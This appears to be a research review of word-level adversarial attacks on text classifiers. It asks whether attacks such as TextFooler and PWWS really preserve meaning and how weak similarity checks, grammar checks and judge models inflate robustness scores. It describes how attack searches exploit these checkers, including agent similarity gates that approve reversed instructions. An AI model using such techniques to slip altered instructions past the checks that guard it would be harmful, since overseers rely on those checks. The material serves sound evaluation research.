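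Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, so the sample was not typical of what the attacks produce. FGA and IGA, variants of the genetic attack, never change more than 20% of the words, which probably helped their ratings for meaning.

Readers who can choose only between positive and negative also can't record smaller changes in sentiment, such as from "good" to "tolerable". *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes a scale that can capture these changes, with readers rating sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

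### Why "around 90% invalid" overstates the case

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered test items based on a popular set of language tasks. According to its summary, around 90% of the items that attacks generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but this figure includes many items that no annotator judged.

The items went through four filters. First, an item had to fool three models, although the attack had targeted only one. Second, word-level attacks could change at most 15% of an item's words. Five annotators then labeled each remaining item. The third filter kept an item only if at least four of them agreed on a label, and the fourth kept it only if that label matched the original.

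An appendix gives the losses at each stage for five attacks that alter words. The first four columns of figures below are percentages of all generated items. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of judged items that people rejected.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many changed words | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Rejected by people, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
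| Sentiment of film reviews | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 53% |
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 71% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 58% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 70% |
| Whether two questions are equivalent | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 68% |

The two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the items, while human judgements removed only 10% to 14% of the original total. An item may be valid even if it fools one model but not another, or if a sixth of its words have been replaced.

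The last column is a better guide to invalid items, but it does not describe the attacks' full output either. Requiring an item to fool three models probably raises the share of invalid items, because three good models should all change their answers if the correct answer has changed. The limit on changed words probably lowers that share.

Some rejections would have happened even without an attack. A single qualified annotator labelled unaltered film reviews correctly 89.2% of the time and unaltered MNLI items 80.4% of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently, requiring at least four out of five to give the right label would reject about 9% of unaltered reviews and 25% of unaltered MNLI items. These rates are much lower than the 53% and 71% in the table, so the alterations caused most of the rejections.

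Wang and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For film reviews, it rose from 0.26 before filtering to 0.52 afterwards, compared with 0.74 for unaltered reviews. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, it rose from 0.11 to 0.44, compared with 0.68 for unaltered items. Some of the increase was inevitable, since the filter removed items on which annotators disagreed. Even so, the remaining items were apparently still harder to agree on than unaltered ones.

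The rejection rate depended heavily on the type of alteration. Annotators rejected about 63% of the film reviews they saw that had been altered by TextFooler, but only 22% of those altered by TextBugger, which mainly misspells words.

### Six results for the same attack

TextFooler appears in most of these studies, so it allows a comparison in which the attack stays the same.

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
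|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Similarity of film reviews | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserved meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one substitution preserved meaning | 24% accepted; about 4% of whole texts by calculation |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of reviews | 85.9% matched, against 88.78% for originals of all kinds |
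| *AdvExpander* | Whether two questions were equivalent | 71.5% correct, against 85.0% for originals |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentiment of preselected film reviews | 37% accepted by the annotators |

Much of the spread in results comes from differences in the questions. Two groups that asked nearly the same question got similar results. Morris and colleagues asked workers whether a text was real or computer-altered, and the workers picked "computer-altered" for 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the figures were 61.5% and 21%.

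The difference between 4% and 85.9% has two main causes. Hauser and colleagues required every substitution to preserve meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues required only that readers recognise the verdict. The task also matters, because a review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, whereas one wrong word can give two questions different meanings. This may be why the question pairs fared worse in *AdvExpander*.

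The gap between 85.9% and 37% is harder to explain, because both groups asked for the sentiment of reviews. Requiring four of five annotators to agree is stricter than averaging individual answers, but that alone would not produce such a large gap. A more likely cause is that Wang and colleagues' annotators saw only texts that had fooled three models.

Most reviews altered by TextFooler in sentiment tests probably keep their correct label, though they often lose some of their meaning. This estimate does not cover BAE, CLARE, or tasks where the answer depends on details.

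### Newer rewrites

Later studies have found similar problems with other kinds of text. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to alter texts so that classifiers change their verdict but the meaning stays the same. Manual scorers judged that only 11% of the altered texts preserved the meaning. The team then checked a sample itself and found that about half introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a "professional maid", and another 10% failed for other reasons. That would leave around 40% acceptable, so two groups of readers can differ greatly when judging the same team's output.

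*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests language models on altered prompts. Human raters checked prompts with added typing errors and prompts rewritten to resemble those of people who speak English as a second language. A prompt passed if it kept both its overall meaning and the key information for the task. With typing errors, 88.3% passed at the lightest setting and 63.3% at the heaviest. Between 60.0% and 73.3% passed across eight versions of the second-language style, so typing errors preserved meaning better than that style only when there were few of them.

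Language models may be better than people at some kinds of rewriting. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) asked people and language models to alter statements while keeping the meaning, and had 349 other people judge the results. The judges rated the human rewrites, but not the models', lower than the original statements. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about 24% of the total, and none of the models'.

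The judges said whether each statement followed realistically from a three-sentence summary. One summary covered only the family's move and their new dog, which brought them joy and still had a lot to learn. A rewritten statement that changed the date of the move or the price of the dog would follow from that summary just as well as the original.

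## Why automatic checks let changed meanings through

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all screened their altered texts automatically, but readers still rejected many of them. To find out why, Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replacement words that attacks propose and the checks meant to remove bad ones. They found serious faults in both.

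### Three kinds of check

Two of the usual checks compare vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. They compute the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b with n numbers each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

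A word-vector check measures how similar the vectors of the original word and its replacement are. Programs usually learn these vectors from surrounding words, which puts "good" close to "bad" because both appear in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues describe a similarity threshold of 0.7, but the version that Chiang and Lee studied accepts any replacement above 0.5.

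A sentence-vector check compares whole passages, so, as Morris points out, a single swap moves the score less as the text gets longer. TextFooler therefore compares only the 15 words around each change. BAE compares each version with the previous one rather than with the original, so small losses of meaning can add up without failing the check.

The third kind of check looks for grammar errors. LanguageTool, an open-source program, does this with rules that describe known mistakes. Morris and colleagues added it to a stricter version of TextFooler.

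### Where the replacement words come from

PWWS has no such checks, so its output shows what a thesaurus, here WordNet, produces by itself. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and the only synonym WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms from both senses, so it may well produce "I highly urge it".

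Chiang and Lee took 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT topic classifier, and used a program to identify the sense of each word it had replaced. Of the 26,600 swaps, 20.2% used a synonym for that sense and 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense. In 3.8%, only the form of the word changed, such as a verb's tense. One headline, "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides", became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

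The exact shares are uncertain because programs that identify word senses make mistakes, and an appendix to the paper gives 16.2% and 73.2% for what appear to be the same swaps. But human judgements support the same conclusion. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted only 13% of PWWS's substitutions when they saw them in context.

Chiang and Lee also generated lists of 30 candidates from word vectors and from BERT's predictions, which are the sources other attacks use. They counted what the lists contained, and the figures are averages per list.

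| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Much of the last column is plainly unusable. For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the word vectors offered "appliance" for "team" and "gambling" for "sets". However, nobody rated these words, and WordNet is a strict standard. For example, BERT proposed "announces" for "sets", which fits the headline well but isn't a synonym.

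The candidate lists were poor, but probably not as poor as the table suggests, because Chiang and Lee's criteria are strict. They counted only 0.8% of the swaps TextFooler actually made against BERT as synonyms in the right sense, and another 8.3% as synonyms in a different sense or other forms of the word. Yet Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions. Even allowing for differences between the samples, people must have accepted many words that WordNet does not list.

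### How each check fails

With lists like these, preserving meaning depends almost entirely on the checks. Chiang and Lee tested whether a threshold on word similarity could separate synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. For any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right, and recall is the share of right words that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, and is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for guessing.

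The check did well against antonyms (0.980) and random words (0.900 for common words, 0.919 for rare ones). It scored only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, because each word has a single vector for all its senses, so the cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in a travel warning. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove true synonyms before it removes changes of form, which usually break the grammar.

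Chiang and Lee tested sentence similarity by replacing one to ten words in each news item with a single type of word, such as synonyms or antonyms, and comparing the result to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and it made no difference whether the synonyms had the right sense. Even random common words left the average score at roughly 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

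Two stronger encoders available at the time gave much the same result. Two others, trained only to predict people's similarity ratings, were better at telling antonyms from synonyms but still could not tell the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most encoders never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

One test of the grammar checker LanguageTool started with 1,039 news items in which it found no errors. The verbs were then changed by a rule that always produces a mistake. This introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per item, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97. It reported no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers", for example.

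### A search finds the checker's mistakes

These error rates would matter less if attacks picked their changes at random. But an attack keeps searching until it finds a text that meets two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Here f is the classifier, S is the similarity model and ε is the threshold. A text can meet both conditions because the classifier is wrong about it, or because the similarity model is. Morris calls the second kind a second-order adversarial example. For example, the sentence in which "two men" became "two women" passed with a similarity score of 0.93.

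Even with a fairly accurate checker, most of an attack's reported successes can be texts whose meaning has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack generates 1,000 altered texts, of which half keep their meaning (good) and half don't (bad). The checker passes 90% of the good texts (450) and 5% of the bad ones (25), so about 5% of what passes is bad. Now suppose the classifier changes its answer on 2% of the good texts that pass, because it is robust, and on 60% of the bad ones, because their correct answer has often changed. The attack then has 24 reported successes, of which 9 are good texts and 15, or 63%, are bad texts the checker should have rejected. This share rises as the classifier becomes more robust.

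Stricter checks do not remove the problem if they share a weakness. Morris and colleagues raised both of TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee read the resulting texts and found that many of the swaps were ungrammatical changes to a word's form, as in "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted". The high word-similarity threshold favoured such changes, and LanguageTool missed most of them. The swaps usually preserved the meaning, so the stricter checks did reduce the more serious fault, but the search now produced errors that none of them caught.

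Morris measured how easily a search can mislead the similarity model. The first attack replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier. The second replaced at least three words with antonyms, and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. At any given threshold, the first attack succeeded more than twice as often. Morris took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real classifier errors.

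The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the second attack was harder. Many sentences do not contain three words with antonyms that fit. The first attack's successes may also include texts whose meaning changed because a synonym had the wrong sense, but nobody counted them. The experiment shows that second-order examples exist and are not rare, but it does not show what share of an ordinary attack's successes they make up.

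In the same paper, Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches two texts word by word using vectors that depend on context. The test was how often each checker scored a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary pairs of questions, the encoder scored 0.827 and BERTScore 0.764. On pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, which most resemble attack texts, the encoder scored 0.608 and BERTScore 0.662. Yet when Morris attacked both, the encoder held up better in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. A checker that does well on a fixed set of pairs may still fail against an attack that searches for texts it will accept.

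### Similarity scores do track human judgement on average

Hauser and colleagues were highly critical of these attacks, but they found both kinds of similarity score informative. They pooled the 400 substitutions that people had rated in context and grouped them by score. People were more likely to accept substitutions with higher word similarity or higher sentence similarity, and both correlations were strong.

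This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results. The pool included many replacements from BAE and BERT-Attack, which were often unrelated to the original word. Similarity scores are good at detecting unrelated words, but have more trouble telling a right sense from a wrong one. Hauser and colleagues also found that all four attacks tend to choose words with low similarity to the original, so most of the items come from the low end of the scale, where people accept the fewest replacements.

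Requiring high sentence similarity didn't guarantee that substitutions preserved meaning either. BAE requires a similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, yet people rated BAE's substitutions lower. Very high thresholds also exclude substitutions that people accept, some of which scored well below the thresholds Morris and colleagues recommend. Similarity scores can filter out obviously bad substitutions, but they aren't enough to show that the rest are valid.

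### Newer text embeddings

Developers still use cosine thresholds in AI agents, for example to decide whether a rewritten instruction means the same as the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited such a check in a working agent system. The check was meant to flag any rewrite with a cosine below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, and the lowest of them scored 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in one instruction gave a score of 0.9608.

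A higher threshold would not have helped much. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, and no threshold did much better than chance at separating them from the altered instructions. The check did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities, where the altered instruction usually scored higher than the faithful rewrites. It performed close to chance on deleted conditions and negation.

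Frias points out that reversing an instruction usually means changing only one or two words, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In Frias's examples, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original and a full restatement about 6%. A check that depends mostly on wording will therefore pass the reversals and reject the restatements. This is a particular problem for paraphrase tests, which need to keep faithful rewrites that use new wording.

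The newer models can detect some changes in meaning, however. Frias also built a set of 80 pairs in which faithful and unfaithful rewrites shared equally many words with the original. The two best models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, while the one in the audited system was still at chance. But the best threshold shifted by a median of 0.26 between rewrites with wording close to the original and those with more distant wording, so no single threshold worked for both. The study is small, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions and one annotator.

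*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models on four kinds of change: adding a negation, swapping who does what to whom, using an antonym, and using a broader term such as "bird" for "penguin". Each model had to score a translation of an English sentence as closer to that sentence than to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect, and no model was perfect on any large set. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs with one altered sentence than on single sentences. Many of the translations were in rare languages, which lowered the scores, so an English-only check should do better.

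Numbers are a more serious weakness. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 on a test of telling numbers apart, where guessing gives 0.5, and scored at chance on four-digit whole numbers. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between two numbers depended more on their spelling than on their values for 19 of 24 models, which likely explains the low scores. An embedding-based check may therefore rate a flight at 11:00 and one at 11:30 as almost identical.

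*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on examples written by a language model made an encoder much better at negation without hurting its general performance. This doesn't show that the encoder would also notice a changed date.

### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. A tester can use it to check whether the original and altered texts each follow from the other. This check can detect an added condition, such as "morning" in "a morning flight", that a similarity score would miss.

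Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, compared this method with embeddings and a judge model, a language model that rates whether two texts are equivalent. The test consists of 373 edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, in French. Each edit changes what the law requires but leaves about 93% of the words alone, such as replacing "must" with "may". For a sentence s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, Baral calculates

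margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)),

where m is the average score that a method gives to a pair. The margin is 0 if the edit makes no difference to the score and 1 if the edited sentence scores as low as an unrelated one.

One BERTScore model gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to edited ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones. Editing lowered the score by 0.018, compared with 0.807 for unrelated sentences, so the margin, which is the ratio of the two drops, was 0.022. None of the seven embedding and BERTScore methods had a margin above 0.039. All seven scored the identical pair above the edited one every time, but the difference was far too small for a threshold to detect. The margin was 0.370 for the judge model and 0.670 for the two-way entailment check.

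The kind of edit also mattered. These margins are averages over all 13 methods, including simple word counts, so their order is more informative than their size.

| Edit | Number of items | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | 21 | 0.333 |
| "Before" and "after" exchanged | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "Must" changed to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "May" changed to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
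| "All" changed to "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "And" and "or" exchanged | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer and insured exchanged | 14 | 0.035 |

Swapping the insurer and the insured reverses who owes what to whom, and yet it had the least effect.

The entailment result may be too favourable. As Baral acknowledges, the edits resemble the training examples for entailment models, and the test contains no harmless rewordings, so a method that marked down every change would also do well. Even identical sentences averaged only 0.784. In Frias's audit, an entailment model separated good rewrites from bad ones fairly well on one set of instructions (0.831) but barely better than chance on a separately written set (0.533).

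### Judge models

Judge models do well when nobody has searched for their mistakes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed benchmark questions by adding typing errors, extra characters and paraphrases. A judge model rated 99.8% of the sampled questions as keeping all the crucial information. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have made its ratings lenient. But *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports similar results from people. Five annotators judged whether the questions in 1,072 pairs from an automatic checking pipeline asked "the exact same thing", and they agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs.

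Judges can also expose faults in the method used to alter texts. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates altered texts, the judge rated all formatting changes as preserving the meaning, but only 74% of changes to individual words. The checks also uncovered two bugs in the tool.

Small changes of meaning are harder for judges to catch. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model add or remove negations in product reviews while keeping the opinion, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". An edit counted only if two judge models agreed that the opinion and its strength were unchanged. Two language-model readers still objected to 12% to 22% of the approved edits, mostly ones that added a negation. Some objections were that the opinion or a fact had changed, and others were that the text no longer made sense. Agreement between the two judge models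 was also only poor to moderate.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits to the claims should change the verdict. At settings where the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They detected a wider scope, such as "in all basins" for "in this basin", more often than greater certainty, such as "improves" for "may improve". This task is harder than checking equivalence, because a judge that rates each claim separately cannot compare the two wordings. Still, the results show that a judge's consistency on harmless edits is no evidence that it will detect a change in meaning.

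The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the model. In Baral's test, the judge used a detailed scale that deducted a point for each legal error, so a clause with one fatal change could still score well. When a plain instruction replaced the scale, the same model's margin rose from 0.421 to 0.687. With the detailed scale, the judge gave 4.72 out of 10 when a duty became an option, but 8.02 when an option became a duty. Neither version was equivalent to the original, so the judge was apparently rating how serious the change was.

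Judges can also be too strict. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a judge rejected 16.9% of negated questions on the grounds that the negation had changed more than it should. About 84% of the rejected questions used "never", which the judge treated as adding a claim about time. Its verdicts matched human ones on 77% of a sample. Rejecting good items is less harmful than accepting bad ones, but here it removed one kind of wording far more often than others, so the remaining items were no longer representative.

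Changed meanings also get through when a search has to satisfy a model acting as judge. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to reword exam questions and kept the versions that made a target model most likely to choose a particular wrong answer. A stronger model then checked each candidate for equivalence rather than similarity, because "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" are very similar but have different solutions for p. The checker received the correct answer and had to confirm, among other things, that the new question had the same answer.

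Liang and colleagues report almost no equivalence errors in the final questions, but they measured this with the same checker that had selected them. When they compared the checker with two human annotators, the annotators rejected 22.6% and 32.3% of the questions it had accepted. The checker had rejected no question that either annotator considered equivalent. The reported figures fit a sample of only 52 questions, of which the checker accepted 31, so the exact rates are uncertain. They are still about ten times the 2% to 3% disagreement in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Part of the gap may come from harder questions or a weaker checker, but we would also expect a search that rewards wrong answers to widen it.

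## How invalid items distort a robustness score

A robustness score counts failures, and invalid items usually make up a much larger share of the failures than of the items tested. A check that lets through only a few bad rewordings in every hundred can therefore still distort the score. One example is the automatic check in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, which people disagreed with on only 2% to 3% of pairs.

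### Two failure rates in one score

Let v be the share of altered items that are invalid, a the model's failure rate on those items, and b its failure rate on the valid ones. The observed failure rate is

F = v × a + (1 − v) × b.

The first term counts the items that are both invalid and marked wrong, so invalid items make up va / F of the failures. The rate a tends to be high because the tester marks a model wrong for reading the altered text correctly.

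Suppose that 4% of test items are invalid (v), and that the model fails 90% of the invalid items (a) and 6% of the valid ones (b). In a test with 1,000 items, the model then fails 36 of the 40 invalid items and about 58 of the 960 valid ones. The observed failure rate is 9.4% instead of 6%, and invalid items make up about 38% of the failures.

A tester who knew v and a could correct the score, since b = (F − va) / (1 − v). But when failures are rare, a small error in v can change b a lot. If F is 5% and a is 90%, b is 3.3% if 2% of the items are invalid, but 0.5% if 5% are.

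Invalid items can also reverse a ranking, because models fail them at different rates. Suppose again that 4% of the items are invalid. A careful model fails 6% of the valid items and 90% of the invalid ones, so its observed failure rate is 9.4%. A careless model fails 7% of the valid items but only 30% of the invalid ones, because it often misses the changed word. Its observed failure rate is 7.9%, so it looks more robust than the careful model.

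### Keeping any failure among ten rewordings

A tester may reword each task several times and count the task as failed if the model fails any version. With ten rewordings and independent failures, the share of failed tasks is 1 − (1 − F)¹⁰, or about 63% at the same rates as before. If only failures on valid rewordings count, each rewording has a 5.8% chance (0.96 × 0.06) of counting as a failure, and about 45% of tasks fail. Invalid items therefore add 18 percentage points to this score, compared with about 3 when the tester counts each rewording separately.

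The distortion is worse for robust models. In this table, 4% of rewordings are invalid and the model fails 90% of those.

| Failure rate on valid rewordings | Share of failures due to invalid items | Tasks failed, any of ten | Tasks failed, valid rewordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 92% | 88% |
| 6% | 38% | 63% | 45% |
| 1% | 79% | 37% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% | 31% | 0% |

A model that never failed a valid rewording would still appear to fail almost a third of the tasks.

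Real failures are not independent. A model that fails one version of a hard task will probably fail others, which lowers both figures for failed tasks. Invalid rewordings may also cluster in tasks that are hard to reword. In the extreme case, 4% of the tasks would have only invalid rewordings and the rest would have none, so the distortion would be about 4 points instead of 18.

Attacks try many more than ten versions of a text. On short film reviews, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler queried the classifier an average of 77 times per text, and the genetic attack's search queried it 3,226 times. Some of TextFooler's queries only rank the words, and its candidates for one review are similar, so the 77 queries are not 77 independent rewordings. If they were, then at the rates in the table, even the perfectly robust model would appear to fail 94% of the time.

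A random sample of rewordings shows how often a model fails, whereas a successful search shows only that the model fails on at least one text. The chance of finding such a text grows with the number of attempts. Searching is the right way to test whether spam can get past a filter, since a spammer needs only one version that works. But the result depends entirely on whether that one version is valid.

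A search also favours changes of meaning, as an experiment in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* shows. The researchers asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response after every change. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews.

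Among the reviews the workers altered, 90% of those that did not fool the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with only 58% of those that did fool it. The figures were 98% and 86% for the genetic attack, and 97% and 82% for BAE. The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, which implies that it failed on about 80% of their invalid texts and 38% of their valid ones. These last two rates are approximate because the analysis left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating.

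Selecting for failure also leaves a higher share of invalid items when nobody has reworded the tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, although the tasks that nobody re-examined may have flaws too. In one flawed task, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

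### Raising TextFooler's thresholds

Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler's success depended on lenient constraints. They kept its search method but tightened the constraints, using human judgement to set the thresholds.

They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. With that threshold, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, the raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The third constraint was a grammar check with LanguageTool.

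With the stricter attack, the texts' average ratings out of 5 rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB film reviews, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp business reviews, and from 3.37 to 4.18 on short film reviews. But the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply. The last three rows of this table give the results of removing one constraint at a time, as tested by Morris and colleagues. SNLI and MNLI are sets of sentence pairs.

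| Attack success rate (%) | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All three stricter constraints | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

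The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded as often as the original attack, even with the strict sentence threshold and the grammar checker. The grammar checker made little difference, which is unsurprising given how many errors it misses.

Strict thresholds also reject good substitutions, so the 71-point fall in the success rate on IMDB doesn't mean that 71% of the reviews had yielded only invalid items. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on short film reviews, where TextFooler succeeded in nine and the stricter version in one. Some of the lost successes deserved rejection, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But TextFooler also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, and the classifier's verdict switched from negative to positive. The stricter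 version found no way to fool the classifier on that review.

Hauser and colleagues, who also consider these thresholds too strict, tried intermediate settings on news items and Yelp reviews. They first kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared each altered text with the original instead of the previous version. This alone reduced the success rate from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.9, the rates were 12% on news and 25% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 reduced them to 8% and 11%.

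Across the two studies, success rates for versions of the same attack on Yelp reviews range from 5% to 93%. The rates under strict constraints are not exact measures of valid attacks either, because an average rating of 4 allows for some bad texts, and the Yelp texts averaged slightly below 4.

### A better attack or looser rules?

A new attack can appear to outperform an old one just because its constraints are looser. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack, but TextFooler required a word similarity of only 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

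To separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on short film reviews. With TextFooler's constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. With the stricter constraints, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search did better both times, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 points and changing the search method by at most 4, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints.

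Holding attacks to the same similarity rule can change their ranking. In Hauser and colleagues' results on Yelp, BERT-Attack succeeded 93% of the time, PWWS 92% and TextFooler 90%. When all three had to keep word similarity above 0.5, BERT-Attack fell to 50% and PWWS to 33%, while TextFooler, which already had that rule, stayed at 90%. But the rule favours TextFooler, because it takes its candidate words from the same word vectors used to measure similarity.

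### Evidence of real fragility

Many failures were still real, if a valid attack only has to leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of 170 IMDB reviews, and human raters judged that 93% of the successful texts kept their sentiment. By those figures, TextFooler found a valid attack for about 92% of the reviews, compared with 13.9% for the stricter version on the same kind of review, though against a different classifier.

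The two results are compatible because they are based on different standards. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reverses the meaning of the phrase, but the raters still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. A classifier that labels this review positive has made a mistake, even though the substitution fails to preserve the phrase's meaning. For long reviews and a two-way label, the original success rate was therefore more accurate than the strict one. The 93% is somewhat high because it leaves out texts that raters found neutral, and it does not apply to tasks where one word can change the answer.

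The crowd workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, and 58% of those attacks kept the review's sentiment, so they succeeded with a valid text on about 28% of the reviews. These valid successes took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler. Finding real errors therefore doesn't require the thousands of attempts an algorithm makes.

Human annotators rejected items from the AdvGLUE benchmark if their labels had changed or become unclear. Wang and colleagues found that models still did badly on the remaining items, but they reported average scores across tasks, and the models are now outdated.

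| Model | Original items | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Label changes cannot explain most of these drops. But the scores do not measure how often the models fail on valid rewordings, because many of the items were chosen for the benchmark because they fooled three models based on BERT and RoBERTa. Attacks on film reviews succeeded 63% of the time before filtering, but only 6.5% of the time when counting only texts that passed every filter. The 6.5% figure is probably too low, since the automatic filters also removed valid items.

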